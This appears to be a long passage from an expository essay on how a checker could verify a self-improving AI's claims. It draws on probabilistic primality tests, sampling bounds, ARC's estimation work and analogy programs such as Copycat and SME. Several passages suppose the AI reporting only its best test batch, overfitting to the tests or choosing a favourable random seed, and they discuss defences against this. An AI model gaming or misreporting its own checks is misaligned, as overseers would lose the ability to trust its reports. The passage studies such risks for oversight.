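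The experiment involved no neural network, and its exact checker needed the complete table of right answers. That table has 256 rows for eight inputs and would have about 18 billion billion for 64, since every extra input doubles it. Accepting a repair means concluding that no input makes the program fail, and Lu points out that sampling a critic's objections cannot replace considering all of them. Considering them all requires either an exhaustive search or a certificate that covers every case.

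## Conclusions that rest on samples

When an exhaustive search would take too long and nobody has a certificate, a checker may have to rely on random trials. The trials give stronger evidence when a false conclusion is less likely to pass them. For the claim that a number is prime, mathematicians have proved an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes.

### Two ways to show that a number is prime

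The Miller–Rabin test looks for evidence that a number is composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself. To test 91, a program draws a smaller number at random, raises it to the 45th power (45 is half of 91 − 1), divides by 91 and keeps the remainder. If 91 were prime, the remainder would have to be 1 or 90. Drawing 2 gives 57, which proves that 91 is composite without revealing its factors, 7 and 13. Drawing 9 gives 1, which proves nothing. Mathematicians call numbers like 2 witnesses, and 72 of the 90 numbers below 91 are witnesses. Testing some numbers takes a few extra squaring steps.

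Michael Rabin proved in 1980 that at least three-quarters of the numbers below any odd composite number are witnesses to its compositeness. A composite number therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/4, and 40 independent rounds with probability at most (1/4)⁴⁰, or about 10⁻²⁴. A prime passes every round, so the test can err only by calling a composite number prime.

The risk that an accepted number is composite also depends on how common primes are among the candidates. If a thousand candidates are composite for every one that is prime, a number that passed 40 rounds has up to a 10⁻²¹ chance of being composite. This is still far smaller than the chance that the computer made a mistake.

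A Pratt certificate, which Vaughan Pratt described in 1975, removes the risk. For 97 it consists of the number 5 and the factorisation 96 = 2⁵ × 3. The checker computes three remainders after dividing by 97: 5⁹⁶ leaves 1, 5⁴⁸ leaves 96 and 5³² leaves 35. Because 5⁹⁶ leaves 1, the powers of 5 first return to 1 after a number of steps that divides 96. Every smaller divisor of 96 also divides 48 or 32, and neither 5⁴⁸ nor 5³² leaves 1, so the return takes exactly 96 steps. The powers pass through 96 different remainders on the way, which are all the numbers from 1 to 96. None of these can share a factor with 97, because 5 doesn't, so 97 is prime. For a larger prime, the certificate also includes a certificate for each prime in the factorisation.

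Finding a Pratt certificate can be hard, because it requires factoring the number one less than the prime. Until 2002, mathematicians had no fast procedure that always produced a proof of primality. The Miller–Rabin test was fast from the start, but its users had to accept some chance that a number it passed as prime was composite.

### Whether a reader can use someone else's sample

Mathematicians are happy to encrypt with numbers that passed the Miller–Rabin primality test, but they don't count passing it as a proof that a number is prime. The computer scientist David Harel wrote that such methods will do for "petty, down-to-earth matters such as wealth, health, and survival" but apparently not for mathematical truth. In *What Do Mathematicians Want* (2002), the philosopher Don Fallis looked for a goal connected with knowledge that would explain this attitude and found no satisfactory one.

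Fallis compared trial division, which divides a number by every whole number from 2 up to its square root, with Miller–Rabin, which tests whether a number is prime using randomly drawn numbers. Trial division counts as proof, but for a large number it takes so many steps that a slip is more likely than in the much shorter Miller–Rabin test. Miller–Rabin can also go wrong through an unlucky draw, but drawing more numbers makes that risk as small as anyone likes. Someone who mainly wants to avoid error should therefore prefer Miller–Rabin. Neither method explains why a number is prime, so a preference for proofs that explain is no reason to choose trial division. A written proof can also contain mistakes that nobody finds. Fallis cites two groups of topologists who published contradictory results, and nobody could find the error in either proof. Someone who doubts a Miller–Rabin result can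 check it again by drawing more numbers.

The difference may lie in what an author can pass on to a reader. *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (Easwaran, 2009) calls a proof transferable if a relevant expert can become convinced of its conclusion just by considering its steps. Suppose an author claims that a large number is prime and lists a hundred smaller numbers that are not witnesses to its being composite. If the number is composite, up to a quarter of the numbers below it may still be non-witnesses, and she could have picked all hundred from those. For example, she could pass 91 off as prime by listing 9, 10, 12, 16 and 17. The list is evidence only for a reader who trusts that she chose it independently of the number being tested.

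Agreeing on a fixed list beforehand doesn't solve the problem, because the author can then choose a composite number that passes every test on the list. If everyone tested with 2, 3, 5 and 7, she could present 3,215,031,751, which equals 151 × 751 × 28,351 but passes all four tests.

In *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, Jackson (2009) replied that readers can draw their own random numbers. Published proofs also leave work to the reader. An author may write that 3/10 is less than 4/13, and one reader will check this by cross-multiplying and another by comparing decimals. Jackson regards the author's list of random numbers as history, like a remark about how the author first found a lemma. The mathematics the author passes on is the claim and a method for checking it.

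Easwaran had anticipated this reply. He answered that a reader who draws new numbers obtains new evidence, as a scientist does by repeating an experiment, so the author has not transferred their own argument to the reader. He called such results reproducible and left open whether mathematicians should accept them. Fallis later agreed that the needs of the mathematical community matter, but argued in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* that transferability doesn't explain why mathematicians completely reject random tests.

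Suppose a self-improving AI proposes a revision of itself and reports that the revised version handled 20,000 random tasks without a failure. Fallis defends random tests that are run correctly, and if this one was, the report is good evidence. But the checker doesn't know whether it was. The AI might have run five batches and reported the best, or adjusted the revision until it could handle those particular tasks. Either could happen without any intent to deceive, because a search that keeps whatever scores well can do both by accident. Easwaran's objection is therefore stronger here than it is among mathematicians, who usually have good reason to trust each other's reports.

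Jackson's remedy works if the checker draws the tasks itself after the AI has handed over the revision. Accepting the AI's report of its own samples means trusting the AI, so the report is not verifiable. If the checker can test a claim with fresh samples, it can verify the claim up to a known chance of error, although its source of random numbers becomes part of the trusted base. Sometimes the checker can't draw fresh samples, for example when the evidence came from a month of conversations with customers that nobody can rerun.

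Testing a program also lacks the guarantee that makes Miller–Rabin unusually strong. By Rabin's theorem, every odd composite number has at most a one-in-four chance of passing a round. Easwaran contrasts this with Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have checked it for millions of numbers, but nobody knows how likely a false conjecture would be to pass those checks. Testing a program is more like checking Goldbach's conjecture, because a faulty program may fail on three inputs in four or on one in a trillion. Passing tests on a sample of inputs can only put an upper bound on how often the program is likely to fail.

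### How many trials a failure rate needs

Hoeffding's bound gives a sufficient number of trials for estimating a failure rate. If *p* is the true failure rate and *p̂* is the share of failures in *n* independent trials, the probability that the two differ by at least *t* is at most 2e^(−2*nt*²). For an estimate within 0.01 of the true rate with 95% confidence, *t* is 0.01 and the bound is 0.05. Then 2*n* × 0.0001 must equal ln 40, or about 3.69, so *n* is about 18,400.

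This figure doesn't depend on how complicated the program is or how many inputs it could receive. Raising the confidence to 99.9% takes only about 38,000 trials. Narrowing the margin to 0.001 takes about 1.84 million, because dividing the margin by ten multiplies the number of trials by a hundred. The bound is conservative because it has to hold whatever the true rate is. The approximation that pollsters use gives about 9,600 trials for the original margin.

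A margin of 0.01 is too wide if one failure in ten thousand would be a disaster. When a test produces no failures, the rule of three gives a much tighter limit. The chance that a program with failure rate *p* gets through *n* trials without a failure is about e^(−*np*), which falls below 5% once *np* exceeds about 3. So after *n* trials with no failures, a checker can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. For 18,400 such trials, the limit is about one in 6,100.

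By the same rule, it would take 300 billion trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 10⁻¹¹, the level that a billion consecutive self-changes would require. At a thousand trials a second, the testing would take nine and a half years. A single failure would raise the number of trials needed to about 470 billion.

The 95% confidence level is a property of the test. A program whose failure rate is at or above the limit would pass at most one time in twenty. That chance of a wrong pass accumulates when a gate tests many self-changes, so the gate has to divide its allowance for error among them.

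Both formulas also assume that the trials are independent and that the inputs people care about come from the same distribution as the sample. Suppose a program always fails on one obscure file format, which appears in one request in a billion. A million random trials will almost certainly miss the fault. If a popular product then adopts the format and it comes to appear in 1% of requests, the failure rate will rise to at least 1%, although the program hasn't changed.

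A checker can allow for a moderate shift in the inputs. If no input becomes more than a thousand times as likely as before, the failure rate can't rise more than a thousandfold, so a limit of 10⁻¹¹ becomes 10⁻⁸. But when people look for inputs that break the program, an input that almost never appeared in the sample may appear every day. Self-improvement can also shift the inputs, because people will give a more capable version tasks that they never gave the old one.

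### What a recorded seed shows

Computers usually produce "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting value called the seed. If the AI records its seed, anyone with the same program can repeat the run and get the same tasks and failures. Repeating the run helps the checker catch a false report or track down a bug, but it provides no new evidence about the failure rate, because it uses the same sample and will miss any fault the first run missed.

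The AI may also have chosen the seed to get the result. In the test of 91, each draw has one chance in five of giving a non-witness, so all five draws give non-witnesses about once in 3,125 attempts. An AI that tried a few thousand seeds would probably find one that makes 91 look prime. With 40 rounds, this would be infeasible because it would take at least 10²⁴ attempts on average. With a test that gives 95% confidence, it might take only twenty. The checker should therefore choose the seed itself, and only after the AI has committed to a revision.

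A run can also justify a conclusion without being repeatable. An engineer who picks her tasks at random using electrical noise and keeps no record of them can't reproduce the run, but she has as much reason to believe her estimate as if she had recorded a seed.

### Whether randomness is ever needed

In blog posts from 2008, Yudkowsky argued that randomness never improves an algorithm in principle. The expected result of choosing at random is an average of the results of the possible choices. At least one choice must do no worse than that average, and someone who understood the problem well enough could pick it. If adding randomness helps, the earlier method had a flaw that could be fixed without randomness.

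If a program's output depends on only ten bits of its input, there are 1,024 cases to check. A checker with time for 512 runs covers 512 cases by going through the list in order, but only about 400 on average by drawing cases at random, because some draws are repeats. Primality can also be tested without random numbers, as the AKS test of 2002 does, although it is much slower in practice than the randomized Miller–Rabin test.

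The usual reply is that the averaging assumes nobody picks the problem after seeing the choice. A player who always plays rock loses every round of rock-paper-scissors to an opponent who knows it, while a player who chooses at random loses only a third of the rounds on average, whatever the opponent does. Similarly, a checker who always tests for primality with 2, 3, 5 and 7 wrongly accepts 3,215,031,751 as prime. Random draws help here because the opponent can't predict them. Yudkowsky's calculation is still correct for a problem that isn't chosen in response to the method. But when a self-improving AI has adapted to its tests, a checker has good reason to draw tests at random, because the AI can exploit predictable ones.

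### Estimating behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wants to estimate how often a neural network will do something by analysing its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million, so the probability of the catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Detecting it by running the whole system would take about 10¹⁸ samples, while estimating the three conditions separately would take about three million. This saving depends on the conditions being independent. If they shared a single cause, the probability of the catastrophe could be as high as one in a million.

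Running a network on *N* random inputs estimates its average output with an expected squared error of *V*/*N*, where *V* is the variance of the output across inputs. ARC's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that some "mechanistic" method can always match this accuracy in about the same time if it is given a suitable explanation of the network's structure. The explanation must be roughly no longer than the network's weights. Because an explanation could simply state the answer to a single question, ARC requires the method to handle a whole range of questions about the network and averages the error over randomly chosen ones.

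ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is never to assume that a network's unexamined behaviour resembles its examined behaviour. Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of a hundred sampled inputs. Someone relying on sampling would conclude that its average output is close to 1. A mechanistic estimator that started from a guess of 0, with no explanation of the network, would correct its guess for those hundred inputs and leave it at 0 for all the others. This counterintuitive result makes sense if training may have produced a network that behaves well only on inputs resembling tests. According to one ARC researcher, a mechanistic method may use random numbers to choose what to examine, provided that it doesn't generalise from what it finds.

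The conjecture rests on the idea that if a network's average output differs from a simple prediction by more than chance allows, something in the network's structure must cause the difference, and an explanation could identify that cause. The conjecture is bold, and Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that it would imply that one can estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

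They proved a version of it for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and applies a fixed function to the results. In their theorem, the weights are random and the inputs follow a bell curve. Their method uses the known distribution of the inputs to work out the distribution of values in each layer in turn. It tracks the averages, how the values vary together and, in more accurate versions, further quantities called cumulants that measure departures from a bell curve. It gets the average output from the last layer without running any inputs through the network.

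For a network of fixed depth with *n* units in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε. The best method takes time proportional to *n*/ε² when ε is small enough, so its advantage grows with the network's width. In experiments with 256 units per layer and four hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. The factor was around 1,000 with two hidden layers, but with eight, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling.

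The result for rare events matters more for safety. Below a probability of 1/*N*, an estimate from *N* samples has a larger typical error than guessing zero. Most sets of *N* samples contain no events, and a set that contains one gives an estimate of 1/*N*, which is too high. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of their networks so that an output counted only if a value exceeded a high threshold. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, their method had a relative error below 30% for events 100 times rarer than one in 5,695, or about one in 570,000. By the rule of three, sampling would need about 1.7 million trials with no events just to show that events were rarer than that.

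These results don't yet extend to trained networks, which are the ones people use. The method tracks only the departures from a bell curve that are largest in a random network, and training can make others important. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests giving the estimator advice about which departures to track and updating that advice at every step of training. Nobody has made this work in general. An ARC researcher writes that they don't yet fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this type, and ARC's *AlgZoo* consists of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that are still uninterpreted. Even for random networks, matching sampling on very deep or narrow ones is an open problem, and ARC has announced a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods. The reported gains are in the number of arithmetic operations, and the current code often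 takes longer to run than sampling.

The theorem also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, which nobody has for real users' requests. ARC is willing to learn about those requests by sampling. Its researcher argues that training may have shaped a model to fool people, but nothing has shaped the world's inputs that way. This argument is reasonable for ordinary requests, but not for requests from users trying to break the model.

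Hoeffding's bound holds for any network, including one that an adversary designed, as long as the checker draws the inputs. Even a successful estimate would lack that guarantee, because the theorem of Wu and colleagues limits only the average error over random networks. A low estimate for one particular network could be badly wrong.

An estimator for trained networks would also depend on its explanation, which ARC doesn't require to be verifiable. Cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its finished code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC therefore plans to use a second algorithm that runs during training and produces the explanation. If training happened to select weights with an unusual average output, the explanation could include this fact, and the estimator would have to use it without checking it. ARC considers a version with verifiable explanations,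 but it would multiply the running time by roughly the size of the network, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible. If an AI trained its own successor, the checker would have to rely on the record of that training and the program that wrote the explanation.

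## How a program chooses an analogy

Certificates and random trials test a claim that has already been stated. Before a system can state a claim, it often has to decide which past case the new one resembles, and that choice determines what it carries over. The repair program described at the start reported that a similar change had once sped up its scheduling routine. Suppose it had relied on that resemblance alone, with no argument about skipping. The scheduler had kept a list of jobs that crashed and stopped running them. If the program matches jobs with patches, it will skip patches that have already failed on the same fault, which loses nothing. If it matches jobs with faults, it will list every fault on which a patch has failed and stop trying to repair it. The mistake is in that second matching, because the steps after it are valid. The program has a rule to skip listed faults, and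 this fault is on the list, so the program skips it.

### Copycat's letter strings

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, wanted the smallest setting in which an analogy could still be good or bad. In *The Copycat Project* (1984), he chose strings of letters. A typical problem says that *abc* changes to *abd* and asks how to change *ijk* in the same way. Almost everyone answers *ijl*, because they see the change as replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. But *ijd* follows just as strictly from the rule "replace the last letter by *d*". With *iijjkk*, most people change both *k*'s and answer *iijjll*. They replace the idea of a letter with the idea of a group of letters, a kind of substitution Hofstadter calls a slippage.

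Mitchell's doctoral thesis, *Copycat* (1990), described a working program that solves such problems. The program has about 60 concepts, including successor, leftmost, group and opposite, linked in a network called the Slipnet. Each concept has a number, its activation, which rises when the program finds an example of the concept. Activation spreads to neighbouring concepts and then decays. The shorter the link between two concepts, the more easily one can slip into the other. Link lengths change during a run. Once "opposite" becomes active, for example, right can slip into left more easily, and successor into predecessor.

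The Workspace holds the three strings and everything the program has built on them, such as links between neighbouring letters, groups of letters, and correspondences between the old string and the new one. Small pieces of code called codelets build these structures, and adding one link takes three codelets. A scout picks two neighbouring letters, say *b* and *c*, and looks for a relation between them. If it finds one, a strength-tester calculates how strong the link would be and decides, partly at random, whether to continue. A builder then tries to add the link, which must win a contest against any existing link that conflicts with it. The stronger link is more likely to win, but the weaker one sometimes does.

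Each waiting codelet has an urgency, and the program picks the next one to run at random, with probability proportional to urgency. *The Copycat Project* (Hofstadter and Mitchell, 1995) explains that if the program always ran the most urgent codelet, the less urgent ones would never run, and it could never discover that an idea that seemed unpromising was good. This weighting lets the program explore many ideas at once while spending most of its time on the promising ones.

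The temperature controls how random these choices are. It starts at 100 and can fall towards 0. The program calculates it from how poorly each letter or group fits into the structures built so far, giving more weight to the important ones. If one letter is twice as salient as another, a codelet is twice as likely to pick it at a middling temperature. At a very high temperature the two letters are almost equally likely, and at a very low one the odds are much greater than two to one. Raising the weights to a power has this kind of effect. A power of 3 turns odds of 2 to 1 into 8 to 1, and a power of one half turns them into about 1.4 to 1. The temperature doesn't follow a fixed schedule, and if a promising structure collapses, the temperature rises again and the program goes back to exploring more widely.

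Meanwhile, other codelets describe the change from *abc* to *abd* as a rule, usually "replace the rightmost letter by its successor". Finally, the program rewrites the rule according to the slippages in the Workspace and applies it to the new string.

### What *xyz* becomes

If *abc* becomes *abd*, what does *xyz* become? Many people say *xya*, but in Copycat's alphabet nothing follows *z*. Hofstadter and Mitchell excluded that answer to see how the program would recover when its first attempt failed.

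The program usually begins by matching the strings in order, *a* with *x*, *b* with *y* and *c* with *z*, and then looks for the successor of *z*, which has none. Mitchell found that this happened in 98% of runs, and that the program hit this obstacle an average of nine times per run. The temperature can then rise, which allows the program to break up structures it would otherwise keep.

One solution is to keep the matching and change the rule to "replace the rightmost letter by *d*", which gives *xyd*. Another is to change the matching. The letter *a* is leftmost in its string and first in the alphabet, while *z* is rightmost and last. If *a* corresponds to *z*, leftmost slips to rightmost and first slips to last. Both slips are between opposites, so they support each other and strengthen the correspondence. Read from right to left, *xyz* moves back from the end of the alphabet, while *abc*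 moves forward from the start, so successor slips to predecessor. The letter *c* now corresponds to *x*, the rule becomes "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor", and the answer is *wyz*.

The program can also make only some of these changes, which leads to other answers:

| Answer | Letter that changes | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| *xyd* | rightmost | the letter *d* |
| *wyz* | leftmost | its predecessor |
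| *yyz* | leftmost | its successor |
| *xyy* | rightmost | its predecessor |
| *dyz* | leftmost | the letter *d* |

Mitchell ran the problem 1,000 times. More than three-quarters of the runs ended in *xyd*. The answer *wyz* was a distant second, but it had the lowest average final temperature, 14. The answer *yyz* was third most common, and the program rarely gave *xyy* or *dyz*.

Mitchell (2001), in *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System*, reported a similar split when the program had to change *mrrjjj*. In 1,000 runs it answered *mrrkkk* 705 times, with an average final temperature of 43, and *mrrjjjj* only 42 times, with an average of 21. The rarer answer depends on noticing that the group lengths, 1, 2 and 3, increase as *a*, *b* and *c* do, so the last group should grow to 4. Mitchell treats frequency and final temperature as rough signs of, respectively, how obvious an answer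 is and how good it is by the program's own measure.

### Which parts of the choice a checker can test

A checker can confirm that a mapping is consistent without knowing how the program found it. For *wyz*, it would confirm that each letter has one counterpart, that the slippages don't contradict each other and that the rewritten rule turns *xyz* into *wyz*. But *xyd* passes the same test, and so does *dyz*, which combines the clever reversed matching with the most literal rule and which people suggest only as a joke.

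Anyone with a record of the program's final state can also recompute its score, the temperature, because the calculation is fixed. People can test claims about frequency by running the program again with new random numbers. The downloadable version *copycat*, by fargonauts, prints how often each answer appeared and its average final temperature. Its example shows ten runs on *ppqqrr*, which produced *ppqqss* six times, with an average temperature of 23.4, and *ppqqrs* four times, with an average of 37.3. Ten runs are too few to rely on, but Mitchell found that the basic pattern changed little after 100 to 200 runs.

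The temperature is a proxy for the quality of an answer, so it can be computed correctly and still be a poor measure. On *ijk*, the program answered *ijl* in 980 of 1,000 runs, with an average final temperature of 17, and *ijd* in 19 runs, with an average of 23. Most people consider *ijd* a far worse answer than that small difference suggests. Mitchell traced the problem to the temperature formula, which gives too little weight to the strength of the rule. The same weak rule produces *xyd*, so the temperature probably makes that answer look better than it is too.

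Nobody can check whether *wyz* or *xyd* was the right analogy without first defining "right". Hofstadter asked whether there was a general way to tell which of two rival mappings is deeper. He biased his design towards abstract descriptions but warned that a mapping can become too abstract. Asking people doesn't settle the question either. Mitchell gave the *xyz* problem to 34 people and asked for answers other than *xya*. Nine of the answers left *xyz* unchanged, eight were *xyy*, five were *xyd* and only one was *wyz*, although many people find *wyz* the most elegant once they see it.

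Mitchell jokes that anyone who truly preferred *ijd* to *ijl* would have been eaten by tigers in the Pleistocene. The underlying argument is that people's sense of a good analogy evolved where bad ones could be fatal. That gives us some reason to trust our analogies about predators, but much less reason to trust anybody's analogies about changes to a program's source code.

A gate that used Copycat would therefore need a criterion from outside the program. If it accepted the most frequent answer, it would choose *xyd*, and if it accepted the answer with the lowest average temperature, it would choose *wyz*. A checker could confirm that the gate had applied its criterion correctly, but not that this criterion was the better of the two.

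Copycat's designers were trying to understand human minds, not to solve this problem. The Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition's *FARG Research Overview* says that members of Hofstadter's group don't see thinking as a kind of logic or reasoning, and that they are delighted when their programs make stupid errors, which human minds also make. The lack of a justification matters only if someone wants to build a reliable system on the same principles.

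Yudkowsky mentioned Copycat in two early essays about an AI that would improve itself, *General Intelligence and Seed AI* and *The Plan to Singularity*. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) divides general intelligence into five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Most of what Copycat does would fall at the level of concepts, before any deliberation starts. A requirement that an AI justify only its deliberate reasoning would therefore not cover this work, and the AI would have to justify much more if the requirement included its choice of analogy.

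### Scoring analogies by an explicit rule

In 1983 the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed a more definite account of which mapping to prefer, called structure-mapping theory. In her account, an analogy carries over relations between things and mostly ignores their individual attributes. It also favours relations that belong to a connected system over isolated ones, a preference she calls systematicity. Brian Falkenhainer, Kenneth Forbus and Gentner turned the theory into a program, the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME).

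Their best-known example, which Mitchell discusses in her thesis, compares flowing water with flowing heat. A person first describes each situation in a list of statements. In the water situation, the pressure is greater in a beaker than in a vial, water flows from the beaker to the vial through a pipe, and the difference in pressure causes the flow. The beaker is also wider than the vial. In the heat situation, coffee has a greater temperature than an ice cube, and heat flows from the coffee to the ice cube along a metal bar.

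SME pairs statements that use the same relation, so one "greater" statement can match another. It then combines these pairs into larger sets, in which each thing has only one counterpart and the parts of matching statements also match. It scores every set by an explicit rule that rewards connected structure. The beaker's width could match the coffee's temperature, since both appear in a "greater" statement, but nothing else in the water description depends on the width. Pressure is also part of a causal statement, so matching it with temperature scores higher. The heat description includes no causes, so SME proposes that the difference in temperature causes the heat to flow.

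This process involves no random choices, so a second run on the same two lists will give the same result. A checker can also recompute every score from those lists. This makes the choice of analogy easier to inspect than Copycat's.

However, the result depends on how someone wrote the lists. Suppose a person writes that *b* follows *a* and *c* follows *b* in *abc*, and that *y* follows *x* and *z* follows *y* in *xyz*. A program that matches identical relations will pair *a* with *x* and *c* with *z*, the mapping behind *xyd*. Suppose the person instead describes *abc* starting from *a* and *xyz* starting from *z*, working inward from each end of the alphabet. Then *b* is one step in from *a* and *c* from *b*, while *y* is one step in from *z* and *x* from *y*. The same program will now pair *a* with *z* and *c* with *x*, the mapping behind *wyz*. It computes both scores correctly, but the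 person who wrote the lists has effectively chosen the answer.

David Chalmers, Robert French and Hofstadter made this kind of objection in 1992, arguing that finding the right description is a large part of making an analogy, and that SME starts after a person has already done it. Forbus, Gentner and colleagues later replied that other programs can supply SME with descriptions, and that Copycat's designers had also chosen its vocabulary by hand. They were right about the vocabulary, and Copycat's designers also ranked its concepts by depth in advance, with "opposite" above "successor". But Copycat uses that vocabulary to build its own description of each problem, so it can reach both *xyd* and *wyz* from the same strings.

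If a self-improving AI chose its analogies as SME does, its descriptions of past cases would be part of the trusted base. A change to those descriptions could reverse its choice of analogy without altering the scoring rule, so a checker that examined only the scoring would miss it.

### Language models

Large language models can solve many analogy problems, though nobody designed them specifically for that. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu claimed that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to solve such problems and matched or beat people on most of their tests. The tests included letter strings and the Digit Matrices, which are grids of numbers modelled on a standard visual reasoning test, Raven's Progressive Matrices. GPT-3 solved the grids without seeing any worked examples. But Webb and colleagues pointed out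 that a person taking the visual test must first pick out the objects and separate features such as shape and size, whereas the digit version supplies these parts as text. As with SME, people had already described part of the problem for the program.

GPT-3 might also have done well on letter strings because the ordinary alphabet appeared so often in its training text. Damian Hodel and Jevin West therefore tested it with randomly reordered alphabets and with larger steps between letters, and it did poorly. Martha Lewis and Mitchell extended this approach in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). For example, if the alphabet in a problem runs *a*, *b*, *c*, *m*, the successor of *c* is *m*, and a solver that answers *d* has relied on the usual order.

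*Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) summarises Lewis and Mitchell's tests, which also used symbols in place of letters. People did significantly better than every model tested, and the models did significantly worse after even small changes to the alphabet. Some wrong answers came from replacing the last letter with a fixed character instead of working out how the letter had changed, which is the same kind of rule that produces Copycat's *ijd* and *xyd*.

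Webb and colleagues replied that the models may have failed partly because they were bad at counting, since finding a letter's place in an unfamiliar alphabet can require it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* answers that counting was never supposed to matter in these problems. Hofstadter and Mitchell had ruled out arithmetical facts, such as *t* being eleven letters after *i*. Neither side denies that the models did poorly on the altered problems, but they disagree about whether those problems test analogy, which the scores can't settle.

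Lewis and Mitchell tested GPT models up to GPT-4, so their results don't show what current systems can do. The 2026 summary still relies on those results for letter-string analogies. It also covers a test of analogies between stories. Larger models did better on that test, but their advantage shrank as the stories got longer.

Even a language model that solved every such problem might give a checker little to inspect. Copycat leaves a finished Workspace, and SME leaves a list of matched statements, but a language model that answers *wyz* may produce only the answer, or an explanation that doesn't describe how it reached the answer.

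*Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) defends an older theory that represents words as points in a space and relations as steps between them. If the step from "man" to "woman" has the same length and direction as the step from "king" to "queen", the four points form a parallelogram. The checker could measure how close any four words come to forming one. But it would have to take the positions of the points from the model, which learned them in training, so the model would be supplying the descriptions of what is being compared, which a person writes for SME.

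## What would justify the chosen analogy

No fact makes *wyz* or *xyd* the correct answer to a letter puzzle. Outside such puzzles, most analogies lead to a claim that is true or false, and a checker can ask what makes the claim reasonable to believe. The usual argument compares a known case, the source *S*, with a new one, the target *T*. The two share some features *P*, and the source has a further feature *Q*, so the target probably has *Q* too. In symbols, the premises are *P*(*S*), *Q*(*S*) and *P*(*T*), and the conclusion is *Q*(*T*).

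### Why similarity is not enough

*A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (Todd Davies and Stuart Russell, 1987) illustrates the difficulty with two cars. John's and Bob's cars are both 1982 Ford Mustangs of the same design with the same engine. If John's car is worth about $3,500, Bob's probably is too. But if John's car is red, that gives hardly any reason to think Bob's is. Both arguments have the same form, start from true premises and rely on the same shared features, so something else must make the argument about price better.

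A lack of exceptions doesn't explain the difference either. Someone who has examined a single red robin may have noticed that its legs are longer than its beak and that its beak is scratched. She has seen no exception to either observation, but she would expect only the first to hold for the next robin.

In geometry, two arguments by analogy can rest on the same similarity even though one conclusion is true and the other is provably false. A triangle's medians, the lines from each corner to the middle of the opposite side, meet at a single point. So do its altitudes, the lines from each corner at right angles to the opposite side. A tetrahedron is the solid counterpart of a triangle, with four triangular faces. Its four medians also meet at a point, but its four altitudes usually don't.

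John Stuart Mill proposed counting similarities. If two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, he reasoned, there is a 90% chance that they agree in any other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) objects that nobody has a fixed way to count properties. Two Mustangs share one property if "same model" counts once, and hundreds if every part counts separately. It also objects that the known properties aren't a random sample, because people who favour an analogy emphasise the similarities and critics emphasise the differences. A self-improving AI that searches its records for a precedent can also choose which similarities to emphasise. The more records it searches, the more likely it is to find a case that resembles its proposal in many irrelevant ways.

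Structure-mapping gives more weight to connected relations than to separate features, but a shared relation can count against the conclusion. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Today's Mars is also freezing, so it matches those lakes more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But freezing temperatures make life less likely, so ancient Mars is the better candidate.

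### Causes and critical differences

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the philosopher Mary Hesse set two conditions for an argument from analogy. The features that the two cases share must be causally linked to the feature being inferred, and the cases must not differ in any essential way. A car's model and condition affect its price but not its colour, so we can infer the price of Bob's car from that of a similar car, but not its colour. If Bob's car had spent a week under water, that would be an essential difference, and the argument about its price would fail.

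The causal requirement excludes some good arguments. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of laboratory experiments, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Pointed metal rods attracted the fluid, so he predicted that they would attract lightning. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to pointed rods, but his argument was reasonable and his prediction was correct.

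Some bad arguments would also have met Hesse's conditions. Heat passes from hot things to cold ones much as a fluid flows, and many scientists concluded that heat, like water, is a substance whose total amount never changes. In the nineteenth century, James Joule and others showed that work can turn into heat and heat into work. This is an essential difference between heat and a fluid, but nobody could use it to reject the analogy before it was discovered. John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, gives this as one of several failures that requiring a causal connection would not have prevented. He adds that philosophers still don't agree on what a cause is.

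In *Norton's material theory of analogy* (2020), Paul Bartha, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry, allows connections other than causes, such as a mathematical proof or a statistical relationship. He sets two conditions. The person making the argument must state how the shared features are connected to the inferred feature in the source, which he calls the prior association. There must also be no compelling reason to deny that the same connection could hold in the target, which he calls the potential for generalisation. To test for this potential, one lists the features that the prior association depends on. At least one must have a known counterpart in the target, and none may be known to lack one.

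One of Bartha's examples uses the fact that, of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. The conjecture, by analogy, is that of all boxes with the same total edge length, the cube has the largest volume. The prior association is the proof for rectangles. If the length and width add up to *c*, the area is *x*(*c* − *x*), and calculus shows that this is largest when *x* is *c*/2. The proof depends on a formula for the area, a fixed perimeter and a theorem about finding maximums. Boxes have a counterpart for each, since the volume is *xy*(*c* − *x* − *y*), the total edge length is fixed, and a similar theorem covers two variables. The conjecture therefore passes. In this case we can also prove it, because the volume is largest when *x* and *y* are both *c*/3, which makes the box a cube.

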